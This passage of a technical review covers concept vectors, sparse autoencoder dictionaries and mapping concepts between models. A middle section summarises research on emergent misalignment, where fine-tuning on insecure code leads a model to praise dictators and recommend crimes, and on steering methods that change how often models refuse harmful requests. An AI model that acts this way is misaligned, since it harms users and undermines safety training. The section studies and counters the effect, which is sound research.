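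In the hardest test, the model learned 40 object classes and then 60 more in 20 steps, using a bank of 979 concepts. Removing the penalty lowered average accuracy only from 66.9% to 66.1%, but the share of concepts that passed fell from 57.7% to 23.6%. This is unusually direct evidence that a model can keep its accuracy while its concepts stop matching their names. The penalty did not prevent the loss entirely, since 80.6% of concepts passed when the model learned the new classes in five steps instead of 20. The effect was much smaller on CIFAR-100 with a pretrained backbone, where 71.8% of concepts passed after 20 steps with the penalty and 68.8% without it. CLIP judged the concepts in all these comparisons, so the results measure agreement with CLIP rather than with people.

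CI-CBM stayed accurate because of a separate technique in the last layer. For each old class, the method takes the activations of the most similar new class and shifts them so that their average equals the old class's stored average. Shifted goose activations, for example, can stand in for ducks, so the classifier can keep training on classes whose images are no longer available. On CIFAR-100 with 20 steps, accuracy was 67.6% with these substitute activations alone and 16.9% with the concept penalty alone.

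A concept that seems to have disappeared may still be present in a different form. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) train a sparse autoencoder on a network's activations for one task and note which features are often active. After the network has trained on later tasks, they pass the old task's images through it again and check the same features. They then fit a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones. If training only rotated the activations, the map can restore every feature.

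A feature counts as "retained" if it is still active without the map and "recovered" if it returns with the map. A feature that does not return is "decodable" if a classifier can predict it from the new activations and "lost" otherwise. Many features that seemed to vanish came back with the map. For one training method on a sequence of two tasks, almost none stayed missing. Over ten tasks, recovery generally became harder as training continued.

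These results are encouraging for anyone who kept the old images, which are needed to fit the map. Without them, a hidden concept is little more useful than a lost one. The test for calling a concept hidden rather than lost is also lenient, because a feature counts as decodable if the classifier's F1 score is above zero, which takes only one correct detection. The features also have no confirmed names, so a person still has to check what a recovered pattern of activity means.

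## Using human judgements about concepts to direct new training

A concept can keep its meaning and still be one that a model should not use. Suppose a fabric catalogue shows deckchair canvas only in photographs taken on a beach. Sand is then good evidence for canvas, and a "sand" detector may recognise it perfectly, but the catalogue's owner knows that sand has nothing to do with fabric. People often have such knowledge even without labelled target images, so several research groups have looked for ways to put it into a model.

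An engineer can act on a human judgement about a concept by editing a finished model, which leaves the concept vectors unchanged. Acting on it during training is riskier because training changes the weights, so a vector that represented sand at the start may represent something else by the end.

### Deleting concepts from a finished model

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model predicts each label from a weighted sum of concept scores, so the simplest edit is to set one weight to zero. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this on MetaShift, a collection of photographs of objects grouped by what else appears in them. In one scenario, every training photograph of a keyboard also showed a cat, but none of the test photographs did.

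Deleting a large weight lowers the class's total score on every image, so the model favours other classes even when the evidence for this one is good. To correct this, Yuksekgonul and colleagues scale up the remaining positive weights until they add up to the old total. If "keyboard" has weights of 3 for "cat", 2 for "keys" and 1 for "desk", deleting "cat" leaves a total of 3, and doubling the other two restores it to 6. In ten scenarios where they knew the misleading concept in advance, deletion alone raised accuracy by about 3 points, compared with about 9 for deletion with rescaling.

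Engineers usually don't know the misleading concept in advance, so the team also ran a study with 30 volunteers working in machine learning. In each of nine scenarios, a volunteer saw the five classes and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class, and chose which concepts to remove. The volunteers saw no accuracy figures until they had finished. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per scenario.

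| Change to the model | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Deleting the same number of listed concepts at random | 60.4% |
| Deleting the concepts that volunteers chose | 71.9% |
| Deleting whichever concept helps most on the test data, one at a time | 74.0% |
| Retraining on target data | 82.4% |

All 30 volunteers improved the average, and eight of them improved every scenario.

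These figures cover only the affected class, and the edits could have made the other four worse. The results for the version with a residual path suggest that any such harm was slight. The volunteers' deletions raised accuracy on keyboards from 52.0% to 78.8%, which alone would have raised accuracy on all five classes by 5.4 points. Accuracy on all five classes actually rose by 4.7 points, from 76.4% to 81.1%.

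The benefit varied widely between scenarios. For televisions, which had appeared beside fireplaces in training, the volunteers raised accuracy only from 42.0% to 45.9%, while retraining reached 88.0%. Deleting concepts can remove misleading evidence but can't add evidence that the model lacks. The volunteers beat retraining in three of the nine scenarios, including pillows (81.1% compared with 72.0%), so retraining is a useful comparison but not a true upper limit.

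The study also provides evidence that many of the concepts' names, which came from words rather than labelled pictures, were informative. The volunteers' choices of what to delete did 11.5 points better than random ones. Unlike a linear classifier, a volunteer could not have beaten random deletion if the names had been meaningless, such as "yeoxs" and "mdacdbud". This doesn't show that each name was right, since a vector called "cat" that responded to fur would have been just as sensible to delete.

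### Storing corrections and reusing them

In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, a user can correct a concept for one image, but the correction doesn't affect later images. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) proposed a concept bottleneck memory model, which stores each correction with the corrected image's activations from just before the layer that computes the concept scores.

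For a new image with activations $z$, a program finds the closest stored activations $z'$. It reapplies the correction stored with them if

$$\lVert z - z' \rVert \le t$$

Suppose a user has marked a fabric with activations (3, 1) as "not striped", and the threshold $t$ is 1. A new fabric at (3.3, 1.4) is 0.5 away, so the program marks it "not striped" too. A fabric at (5, 1) is 2 away, so the model predicts as usual. Steinmann and colleagues look for the largest threshold at which the reapplied corrections do not reduce task accuracy.

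They tested the method on bird photographs distorted with blur, noise, blacked-out areas and changes of colour. Species classification accuracy rose from 64.8% to 69.1%. Fine-tuning the model on the images used for the corrections reached 74.7%.

A program, rather than people, simulated the corrections, using the dataset's concept labels and the undistorted versions of the test photographs. In most cases, the memory therefore only had to match a distorted copy to a photograph it already held. The corrections were also unusually informative, because the researchers gave every bird of a species the same list of attributes. A full correction nearly identifies the species, so reapplying it to a copy of the same photograph is close to looking up the answer.

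Species accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7% on the photographs that received a stored correction, but the rule left about 87% of the model's mistakes uncorrected. It acted on an average of 289 of roughly 6,000 photographs (about 5%), which is enough to explain the 4-point rise in overall species accuracy. Concept accuracy on those photographs rose from 86.4% to 99.0%. That should raise concept accuracy on the whole test set from 94.7% to about 95.3%, which casts doubt on the 98.7% the paper reports.

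The method did better where the model kept making the same kind of mistake. In one test, the model had to identify a handwritten digit as its concept and then classify it as odd or even. With 95% of the 9s removed from the training data, stored corrections raised accuracy from 91.2% to 94.0%, while fine-tuning reached only 91.8%. When the training digits had misleading colours, the corrections raised accuracy from 68.6% to 74.9%, but fine-tuning reached 88.1%. With an ordinary set of digits, the few remaining mistakes had so little in common that the program never reapplied a correction.

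A harder test moved the model from handwritten digits to photographs of street numbers, with simulated corrections on some of the photographs. Accuracy at telling odd from even rose from 51.0%, about chance, to 57.3%, and concept accuracy rose from 68.0% to 75.3%. The model's concepts were still very poor, since each label contains only one of the ten digits and a detector that always answered "absent" would score 90%.

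The memory can also flag images for a person to check if they resemble past mistakes. On the bird photographs, this ranked mistakes above correct predictions about as well as the model's own confidence did, scoring 0.848 against confidence's 0.837 on the ranking measure used for the skin lesions. When the training photographs had a coloured patch that revealed the species, the memory scored 0.851 and confidence 0.774. On ordinary digits, the memory did much worse than confidence, scoring 0.646 against 0.933.

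A user can read the stored corrections and delete a bad one, which is an advantage over fine-tuning. However, like a concept vector, the memory works with only one backbone, so an engineer who retrains the backbone needs the original images to rebuild the memory.

### Making a network less sensitive to a concept

In *Concept Distillation*, Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023) put a person's judgement into the training loss. The person supplies example images of a concept and says whether the network should depend on it more or less.

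The method uses the gradient of the task loss with respect to a layer's activations, which is the direction in which a small change would increase the error fastest. If this direction is perpendicular to the vector for "sand", a small change in sandiness makes no difference to the error. Gupta and colleagues therefore penalise the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the concept vector $v$:

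$$L_C(x) = \big|\cos\big(\nabla L(f(x)),\, v\big)\big|$$

Training minimises $L + \lambda L_C$, where $L$ is the ordinary task loss and $L_C$ is a penalty based on the cosine between the concept vector and the gradient. Replacing $L_C$ with $1 - L_C$ trains the network to be more sensitive to the concept instead. For example, a concept vector of (2, 1) and a gradient of (1, 2) have a cosine of 4/5, so the penalty $L_C$ is 0.8. If training changes the gradient to (1, −2), the dot product is zero and so is the penalty.

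The main version of the method replaces the task loss inside the cosine with a measure of how far an image's activations are from typical activations for its class, so the penalty can apply to any layer. The typical activations are the centres of several clusters per class, which are updated during training.

A biased network is a poor source for the concept vector. In the researchers' first dataset, each handwritten digit had its own colour; every zero, for example, was red. When they fitted a vector for "red" in a network trained on these digits, its cosine similarity with plain red patches was −0.02. The similarity was 0.29 when they instead used DINO, a large image model trained without labels, and translated its activations into those of the smaller network. They call DINO the teacher and the smaller network the student.

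The test digits had inverted colours, so a network that relied on colour would get nearly everything wrong.

| Training method | Accuracy on digits with inverted colours |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.1% |
| Best earlier method in the comparison | 31.0% |
| Concept loss, vector from the student | 27.0% |
| Concept loss, vector from the teacher | 41.8% |
| The same, plus a penalty on reliance on single pixels | 50.9% |

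The last row gives the paper's headline figure, but the concept loss alone reaches only 41.8% accuracy. The teacher must also have learned the concept. When Gupta and colleagues used a small teacher trained only on grey digits, accuracy fell to 23.6%, lower than with no teacher.

In a test on photographs of faces, the training data contained young women and old men, while the test data contained old women and young men. The concept loss raised gender classification accuracy from 56.9% to 63.0%. The best rival method scored 61.3%, with a spread of 3.3 points across runs, so the difference is small. The concept images came from 48 old women and 48 young men, the cases missing from the training data. Accuracy was almost the same when the concept images contrasted old and young faces more generally.

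The method also applies to networks other than classifiers. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a network that separates a photograph into the colours of the materials and the light falling on them. They penalised the network when its colour output depended on changes in the light, and the squared error of that output fell from 0.066 to 0.052. Training the original network for longer without the concept loss raised the error to 0.080, so extra training does not explain the gain.

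To check that the networks depended less on the unwanted concepts, they repeated Kim and colleagues' test, which measures how often a small step along the concept vector raises a class's score. The share fell from 0.52 to 0.21 for colour in the digits and from 0.78 to 0.13 for age in the faces. A share of about one half would mean no consistent effect, so these falls don't by themselves show the large drop in sensitivity they infer. On this reading, a step along the age vector used to raise the score in most cases and now lowers it in most cases, which is the reverse bias that the absolute value in the loss should prevent. The effects may still have become too small to matter, because the share counts only their direction. Their average size would show whether this happened.

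Gupta and colleagues also provide some of the most direct evidence on whether a concept vector goes out of date during training. In one run with the coloured digits, they refitted the vector after 200 training steps. The concept loss had fallen from 105.98 to 9.51 with the old vector, but it was 20.61 with the new one. (A cosine cannot exceed 1, so these figures must include a weight or a sum over images.) About 88% of the reduction therefore remained with the new vector. The other 12% applied only to the old direction, which no longer quite matched the concept.

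Some of the jump may be noise, because each refit also trains a new translation from the teacher to the student. Refitting twice with no training in between would show how much. The main experiments used the original vectors throughout, because updating them changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points. That small difference doesn't show that the vectors kept their meaning.

### Removing a direction while a language model trains

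Language models have made this kind of control more pressing, because fine-tuning them on a narrow topic can change their behaviour on unrelated ones. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts the experiment by Betley and colleagues that made this widely known. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Its answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48.

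Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 to let a model learn from such data without learning the unwanted concept. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the engineer first fine-tunes the model normally, then runs the original and fine-tuned versions on the same text and subtracts one set of activations from the other. The principal components of these differences, or the features of a sparse autoencoder, serve as candidate directions. A person or another model reads the passages that activate each direction most strongly and decides whether the direction represents the unwanted concept.

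The engineer then fine-tunes the original model while a program removes the chosen directions. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, the program replaces the activations $h$ at each chosen layer with

$$h - QQ^{\top}h$$

If the activations are (3, 1) and the one unwanted direction is (0.6, 0.8), the part of the activations along that direction has length 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 times the direction leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along it. The program removes unwanted directions this way in both the forward and backward passes of training, so the weights adapt without using them. The engineer switches the removal off when training ends.

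This resembles the volunteers' deletion of "cat", except that their edit stays in place, while the finished language model can use the removed directions again. The method works only if the model has learned the wanted behaviour without building the unwanted concept into its new weights in some other way.

Nadaf tested the same operation with directions found before any harmful training. The model read identical answers after two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. The differences in activations gave four directions for each of four domains, including code and sport. The four sets overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would. Most of the shared part lay outside a set of directions for writing style, so style alone did not explain the overlap.

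Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions changed nothing, and adding the directions to the untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. These results are good evidence that the directions affect misalignment. But the model fine-tuned without them also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. The directions came from a contrast between reckless and careful speakers, and harmful advice is reckless, so removing them may have kept the model from learning much of what was in the data.

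Nadaf also found that models fine-tuned separately on different topics had similar directions for misalignment, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for the baseline. In another test, Nadaf edited the weights of a misaligned model after training to clear the directions. The misalignment remained, and about 97% of the structure that carried it had re-formed inside the cleared space, so the directions still mattered. All of these results come from one language model with 14 billion parameters.

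### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering, from the 2025 paper *Persona Vectors* by Chen and colleagues, does the opposite and adds the unwanted direction while the model trains. The engineer starts with a description of a trait, such as flattery. A language model writes pairs of prompts that encourage or discourage the trait, together with questions likely to bring it out. The average activations for answers that show the trait, minus the average for answers that don't, give a vector $v$. At one layer, the program then replaces the activations of every word or word fragment with

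$$h + \alpha v$$

where α sets the strength.

Adding a trait during training can prevent the model from learning it, because the added trait reduces how much the weights need to change. Suppose the original model has a flattery level of 1 and the training answers have a level of 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to supply the missing 4. If the program adds 4 during training, the weights don't need to change to raise the level, and it returns to 1 when the program stops. If the program adds 6, training has to change the weights to lower the level by 2, and the finished model ends at −1. Real models are not this simple, but the example shows why the amount added matters.

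Riché and colleagues compared both methods in nine setups. In each, the training data contained one trait they wanted the model to learn and one they did not. In one setup, the data were French translations of dangerous advice about extreme sports, and the model was meant to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. Measuring both traits is a better test than measuring misalignment alone, because a method that stops the model from learning anything would also prevent misalignment.

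Among the existing methods, preventative steering and inoculation prompting offered the two best trade-offs. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt tells the model to show the unwanted trait, for example by calling it "a malicious, evil assistant". Concept ablation did worse on average, but the uncertainty was large and the comparison wasn't quite even. In four setups, steering got the best result from three candidate vectors. Concept ablation relied on a language model to judge which directions were relevant, though a careful person might have chosen better, and it left a layer unchanged if no direction scored at least 70 out of 100.

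Their own method replaces the vector with an inoculation adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted trait. The engineer attaches it during the main training and discards it afterwards. One version preserved the wanted trait about as well as steering did and suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly. Random weights of the same size had no useful effect, but an adapter for an unrelated trait reduced both traits. Some of the suppression may therefore come from training the model under conditions that no longer hold when people use it, regardless of which concept the adapter represents.

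Inoculation prompting has a related fault. The trait can return when a later prompt merely resembles the training prompt, even if the later prompt says the assistant is *not* malicious. Riché and colleagues checked three setups for such triggers and found none with the basic version of the adapter.

### What a trait vector changes besides the trait

Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering in 2025 partly because it preserves a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also preserves safety. They fine-tuned three models on data showing either sycophancy (flattery) or hallucination (made-up facts), and varied the steering strength from 0 to 3.

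Without steering, fine-tuning raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. The table gives the trait score at the greatest steering strength. It also gives the share of attacks from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, that succeeded without steering and at the greatest strength.

| Model and trait | Trait score with steering | Successful attacks, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|
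| Llama 8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen 7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen 14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |
| Llama 8B, sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen 7B, sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen 14B, sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |

The hallucination vector changed the models' refusals far more than their hallucinations. Most of the change in refusals came at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96%. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths, and the answers stayed coherent, so the change in refusals would not have been visible from either measure.

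One explanation is that the "hallucination" vector also partly represents willingness to comply with any request. Another is that the training data weakened refusals and steering limited this effect. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data left Llama vulnerable to 61% of attacks, compared with 8% for the sycophancy data. The trait score may also be too close to its maximum to show a moderate improvement. Steering an otherwise similar model trained on harmless data would help distinguish these explanations.

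The change happened to make the models safer on HarmBench, but other tests gave different results. When Tang and colleagues steered against sycophancy in the larger Qwen model, its HarmBench result did not change, but it complied with 59% of the unsafe requests in XSTest, up from 42%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Both comparisons of preventative steering evaluated the finished models by their answers, which show whether a trait was suppressed but not whether the original vector still represents it. Training could have changed how the model represents the trait even if the method suppressed it, and an engineer who then used the original vector to monitor the finished model could miss the trait if it returned.

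*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* gives a reason to expect this problem. It reports that a model represents the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently when a prompt gives it a different persona. Larger differences in representation came with differences in how well the trait vectors detected the trait and in how they changed behaviour. Prompts alone caused these shifts, and fine-tuning that alters a model's usual persona could plausibly cause similar ones.

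An engineer can test whether a vector has gone out of date by keeping the prompts and answers that produced it and running them through the model again after training to get a new vector. People then label some of the new model's answers for the trait, and the engineer compares how well each vector identifies the answers that show it. The angle between the two vectors is a poor substitute for this comparison. If the old vector does worse than the new one, it is out of date. If both do badly, the trait may no longer lie along a single direction at that layer, and refitting the vector won't help.

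## Reusing feature dictionaries and translating concepts between models

Refitting one concept vector takes a set of examples and a little computing. Replacing a sparse autoencoder takes far more work, because training one on a language model typically means processing billions of words, and someone must then describe thousands of new features. Engineers therefore try to reuse the old autoencoder's list of features, usually called its dictionary, on new data, on an altered copy of the same model, or on a different model.

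### Using a dictionary as it is

The easiest case keeps the model and changes only the data. *PULSE* (Hao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) took existing autoencoders for two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. It used the autoencoders' features to choose which worked examples to put in a prompt, since some examples help a model much more than others.

For each of 64 questions, they drew 32 sets of examples and measured how far each set raised the model's preference for the right answer. They then compared the sets in pairs and gave feature $j$ the weight

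$$w_j = \frac{\text{average of } \Delta U\, \Delta A_j}{\text{standard deviation of } \Delta A_j}$$

where $\Delta U$ is the difference in helpfulness between two sets and $\Delta A_j$ is the difference in how strongly they activate the feature. They kept only the most positive and most negative weights, 512 of each for Gemma. For a new question, a program looks for examples whose features resemble the question's, and counts each feature in proportion to the size of its weight. It blends the result with an ordinary similarity score over all the features.

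Hao and colleagues learned feature weights for Gemma on each of four datasets (news topics, restaurant reviews, laptop reviews and emotional dialogue) and applied them to the other three. Accuracy averaged 76.05%, compared with 77.34% for weights learned on the dataset they were tested on and 74.92% for the best competing method on each dataset. However, the highly weighted features overlapped little between datasets.

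This could mean that different features carry the same useful information, or that it hardly matters which features get the weight. One control experiment favours the second explanation. In a version without the ordinary similarity score, replacing the chosen features with random ones lowered accuracy by 1.32 points, about as much as the 1.29 points lost by moving weights between datasets. The average also obscures one failed transfer, in which weights learned on news scored 60.94% on emotional dialogue, well below the 68.36% for that dataset's own weights and below the best competing method.

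The dictionary transferred better than the weights. When Hao and colleagues ran the same procedure on raw activations, average accuracy was 73.38%, about 4 points lower than with the autoencoder's features. The features were therefore useful on datasets nobody had trained the autoencoder for, though the experiment did not test whether the features' descriptions were right.

Reusing an autoencoder on an altered copy of the model is a harder test. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned Gemma 2 2B by setting half of the weights in its main layers to zero, which can reduce the computing resources a model needs. They then passed the pruned model's activations through an autoencoder trained on the original. On the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads and adds to, this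 autoencoder explained 86.7% of the variance, compared with 88.3% for one trained on the pruned model. The gap was wider for the output of the attention mechanism, where the figures were 80.2% and 85.9%.

The order reversed when they replaced the residual stream with each dictionary's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. The prediction error rose from 3.125 to 3.234 with the old dictionary and to 3.297 with the new one. A dictionary trained on the copy should have an advantage on both measures, so the new one may have had too little training. In that case, the comparison makes the old one look better than it should.

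Someone reusing named concepts needs to know whether a feature described as "dreams" still responds to dreams. The closest test Gupte and colleagues ran changes the features that control one fact, such as the country a city is in, and checks whether the model's other answers about the city stay the same. The old dictionary scored 0.58 on that fact and the new one scored 0.64. On the birth countries of Nobel laureates, the old one scored 0.79 and the new one 0.63. So the old features still separate such facts about as well as new ones do. But the test uses whichever features control a fact, regardless of their descriptions, so it doesn't show whether those descriptions are still accurate.

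Fine-tuned copies probably behave much like pruned ones. The "usually" in the title of *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane et al., 2024) is a reason to check each copy, but explained variance is a weak check. If fine-tuning adds a new behaviour along a direction that accounts for 1% of the variance, a dictionary with no feature for it loses only about one percentage point, and an engineer who reuses that dictionary to look for new behaviour will miss it.

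### Translating a direction from one model to another

The standard way to translate a concept vector between two separately trained models starts by running the same inputs through both. Let each row of $X_A$ hold model A's activations for one input, let the same row of $X_B$ hold model B's, and subtract each column's average. The best linear map is the matrix that comes closest to turning one table into the other:

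$$W = \arg\min_{W} \lVert X_A W - X_B \rVert_F^2 = (X_A^{\top} X_A)^{-1} X_A^{\top} X_B$$

This is ordinary regression. The second form exists only if A's activations vary in every direction across the shared inputs.

A rotation-only map solves the same problem under a constraint:

$$R = \arg\min_{R^{\top}R = I} \lVert X_A R - X_B \rVert_F^2 = UV^{\top}, \qquad \text{where } X_A^{\top} X_B = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

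The last equation is the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation. The solution keeps the two rotations and drops the stretch $\Sigma$. Despite its name, the method also allows reflections. Statisticians call it orthogonal Procrustes analysis.

With two activations per model, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose that after centring, one photograph gives (5, 0) in model A and (3, 4) in model B, and another gives (0, 5) in A and (−4, 3) in B. A rotation by the angle θ turns $(x, y)$ into $(x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta,\ x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta)$, and the best angle satisfies

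$$\tan\theta = \frac{\sum (x_A y_B - y_A x_B)}{\sum (x_A x_B + y_A y_B)} = \frac{20 + 20}{15 + 15} = \frac{4}{3}$$

so $\cos\theta = 0.6$ and $\sin\theta = 0.8$. If the vector for "striped" in model A is (2, 1), its translation is

$$(0.6 \times 2 - 0.8 \times 1,\ \ 0.8 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 1) = (0.4,\ 2.2)$$

A third photograph gives (3, 1) in A and (1, 3) in B. Its score for "striped" in A is (3 × 2 + 1 × 1)/5 = 1.4, and the translated vector gives the same score in B, (1 × 0.4 + 3 × 2.2)/5 = 1.4. The untranslated vector would have given 1 in B.

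A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it places "striped" and "shiny" as far apart in B as they were in A. If B's own representations of them are farther apart than A's, the rotation misplaces at least one of them. If the models have different numbers of activations, a full rotation is impossible, and a map from the wider model to the narrower one has to discard some directions.

A linear map can stretch and shear, so the right way to translate a concept vector depends on whether it will be used to steer the model or to detect the concept. Suppose B's second activation is always ten times A's, so that (3, 1) in A becomes (3, 10) in B, and the vector for "striped" in A is (2, 1). To push B towards "striped", an engineer should add the mapped vector, (2, 10). Detecting stripes requires a vector that gives the same score as in A, which is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. That vector is (2, 0.1), since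 2 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 7, whereas (2, 10) would give 106. In general, if the map's matrix is $W$, a direction $v$ to add becomes $vW$, and a direction $v$ to read with becomes $W^{-1}v^{\top}$. For a rotation these are the same vector, which makes a rotation harder to misuse.

Neither map can learn about a concept that does not vary in the shared inputs. If all the shared photographs show plain fabric, they contain no evidence of how stripes affect either model, so the map will place "striped" by extrapolating from plain fabric.

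### From image models to stitched language models

An early use of such maps was to link ordinary image networks to text. In *Text-to-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023), Moayeri and colleagues fitted a linear map from a frozen network's activations to those of CLIP. A user can then compare an image's mapped activations with CLIP's text vector for "striped", without labelling any striped photographs. The networks could also classify images from class names alone, sometimes more accurately than CLIP. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), Puri, Berend and colleagues point out that language models have no ready-made equivalent of CLIP, so work on language models has had to find other reference points.

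One option is to use a smaller model from the same family. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, paired models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. In stitching, one model processes the text up to a chosen layer, a map translates the activations, and the other model's remaining layers process the result. They trained two maps together, one from the smaller model to the larger and one in the reverse direction, each with an added constant, and penalised the maps when one failed to undo the other.

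Stitching from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave a prediction error of 3.08, almost the same as the small model's 3.07 but worse than the medium model's 2.77. Stitching from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B gave an error of 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). An error of 3.28 is equivalent to picking at random from about 27 equally likely word fragments, compared with about 11 for the 9B model alone. Chen and colleagues describe stitched performance as close to the original, which fits the GPT-2 result much better than the Gemma result.

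They also moved whole dictionaries from the small model to the larger one. Their method translates the larger model's activations into the small model's space, applies the small model's autoencoder, and translates the reconstruction back. The detecting directions therefore pass through one map and the rebuilding directions through the other, as the stretching example requires. The moved dictionary reconstructed the larger model's activations clearly worse than a dictionary trained on that model. It can detect only what lies in the part of the larger model's space that the small model's space reaches.

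The translated dictionary was more useful as a starting point for training. A Pythia 160M dictionary initialised from it needed 30 to 50% less compute to explain about 90% of the variance than one trained from random values. The translated features changed less during training than randomly initialised ones, but they did change, so their old descriptions need checking again.

Single vectors transferred better on average. Across eight tasks, a classifier trained on Pythia 70M's activations was about as accurate on translated activations from Pythia 160M as one trained directly on the larger model. Translated vectors for making Gemma answer in a chosen language worked as well as the larger model's own vectors for some languages and had almost no effect for others, with few in between. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better.

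Chen and colleagues found a similar split among dictionary features. They had a language model change the subject of sentences but keep their structure, for example by turning a list of fruit into a list of pets. They classed features that fired on every version as structural and the rest as semantic. Structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Most concepts people would want to store are semantic, so an average over all features is a poor guide to whether a concept like "striped" will transfer.

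### One labelled space for several models

Translating between every pair of models soon becomes unmanageable, since ten models make 45 pairs. Puri and colleagues instead map each new model to a single dictionary of described features, which they call a concept atlas. Their main atlas has about 16,000 features from Gemma 2 2B, with descriptions written by an automated system. They ran 500,000 sentences through Gemma and the new model. Because the two models split text into fragments differently, the team recorded only the strongest activation in each sentence for each unit in the new model and each feature in the atlas. This produced a table of activations for each model, and they fitted several kinds of map between the two tables.

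The new models were GPT-2, three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Ministral 8B and three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In the first test, Puri and colleagues translated 100 random atlas features into each model and ranked new sentences by how well they matched the translated vector. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is high when the sentences that activate the original feature come first. Rotation-only maps scored between 0.36 and 0.49, regression scored between 0.13 and 0.23, and a random ranking would score 0.046. Although 0.49 is far above chance, a translated vector with that score still ranks many unrelated sentences above relevant ones.

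The second test gave a more impressive figure. For a neuron in Llama with a known description, a language model wrote 20 matching sentences. The average of their atlas features, translated into Llama, should point to that neuron. The score is 1 if the right neuron ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. Rotation-only maps averaged 0.97, while random ranking would average 0.015. However, that random average corresponds to 454 candidates, the number of neurons left after Puri and colleagues discarded those with unreliable descriptions, so the test probably ranked only those. Ranking all of the layer's roughly 14,000 neurons would be harder, partly because many respond to nearly the same thing.

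The number of shared sentences mattered a great deal, and for regression in an unexpected direction:

| Shared sentences | Retrieval score, rotation only | Retrieval score, regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 50,000 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 100,000 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| 500,000 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

More data should improve a regression's predictions, so the collapse probably comes from using its weights for something other than prediction. Regression finds the combination of 16,000 features that best predicts a neuron, and this combination can give very large weights to features that are rarely active. With only 10,000 sentences, many combinations fit equally well, and standard software picks the one with the smallest weights. This explanation is a guess, but even if it is wrong, a map that predicts activations well can still be a bad guide to which concepts correspond.

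In the third test, Puri and colleagues added translated directions to a model while it wrote, using 10 concepts and 32 opening phrases. They measured how often steering made the model mention a concept when it would not otherwise have done so, at the best of several strengths. The rate was 24% for GPT-2 and 25% for Qwen 3B, and it reached 85% when they steered five layers of Llama at once. Random directions gave between 1 and 2% in the same cases. The language model that judged the text accepted any literal mention of the concept, so text that only repeated "London" would have passed. The test therefore shows that the direction promotes the right words, but it is weaker evidence that the model handles the concept sensibly.

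Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, built a shared space that belongs to no single model. They trained it on Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Falcon3 3B. Each model has its own linear map into the space and another out of it, and all four share two small non-linear networks between these maps. The system was trained to reconstruct each model's activations, to reconstruct one model's activations from another's, and to map different models' activations for the same text to nearby points in the shared space. To add a fifth model, OLMo 2 7B, they trained only its two maps and froze everything else.

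They then trained one dictionary of 32,768 features on the shared space, using the first four models, with 32 features active at a time. Given the same text, any two of these models had an overlap of 0.59 to 0.61 in their active features, which means they shared about 24 of the 32. Pairs that included OLMo, which was not used to train the dictionary, had the same overlap. Random sets of features would overlap by about 0.001.

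The shared dictionary lost more information than a separate one would have. When Kim, Mun and Han replaced OLMo's activations with the shared dictionary's reconstruction, the model's prediction error rose by 0.398, compared with 0.128 for a dictionary trained on OLMo alone. They report that the shared dictionary kept 93.8% of the separate one's usefulness, but their scale defines zero usefulness as the result of wiping out the activations, which raises the error by 4.485. The shared dictionary added three times as much error as the separate one for OLMo, and almost six times as much for Qwen3.

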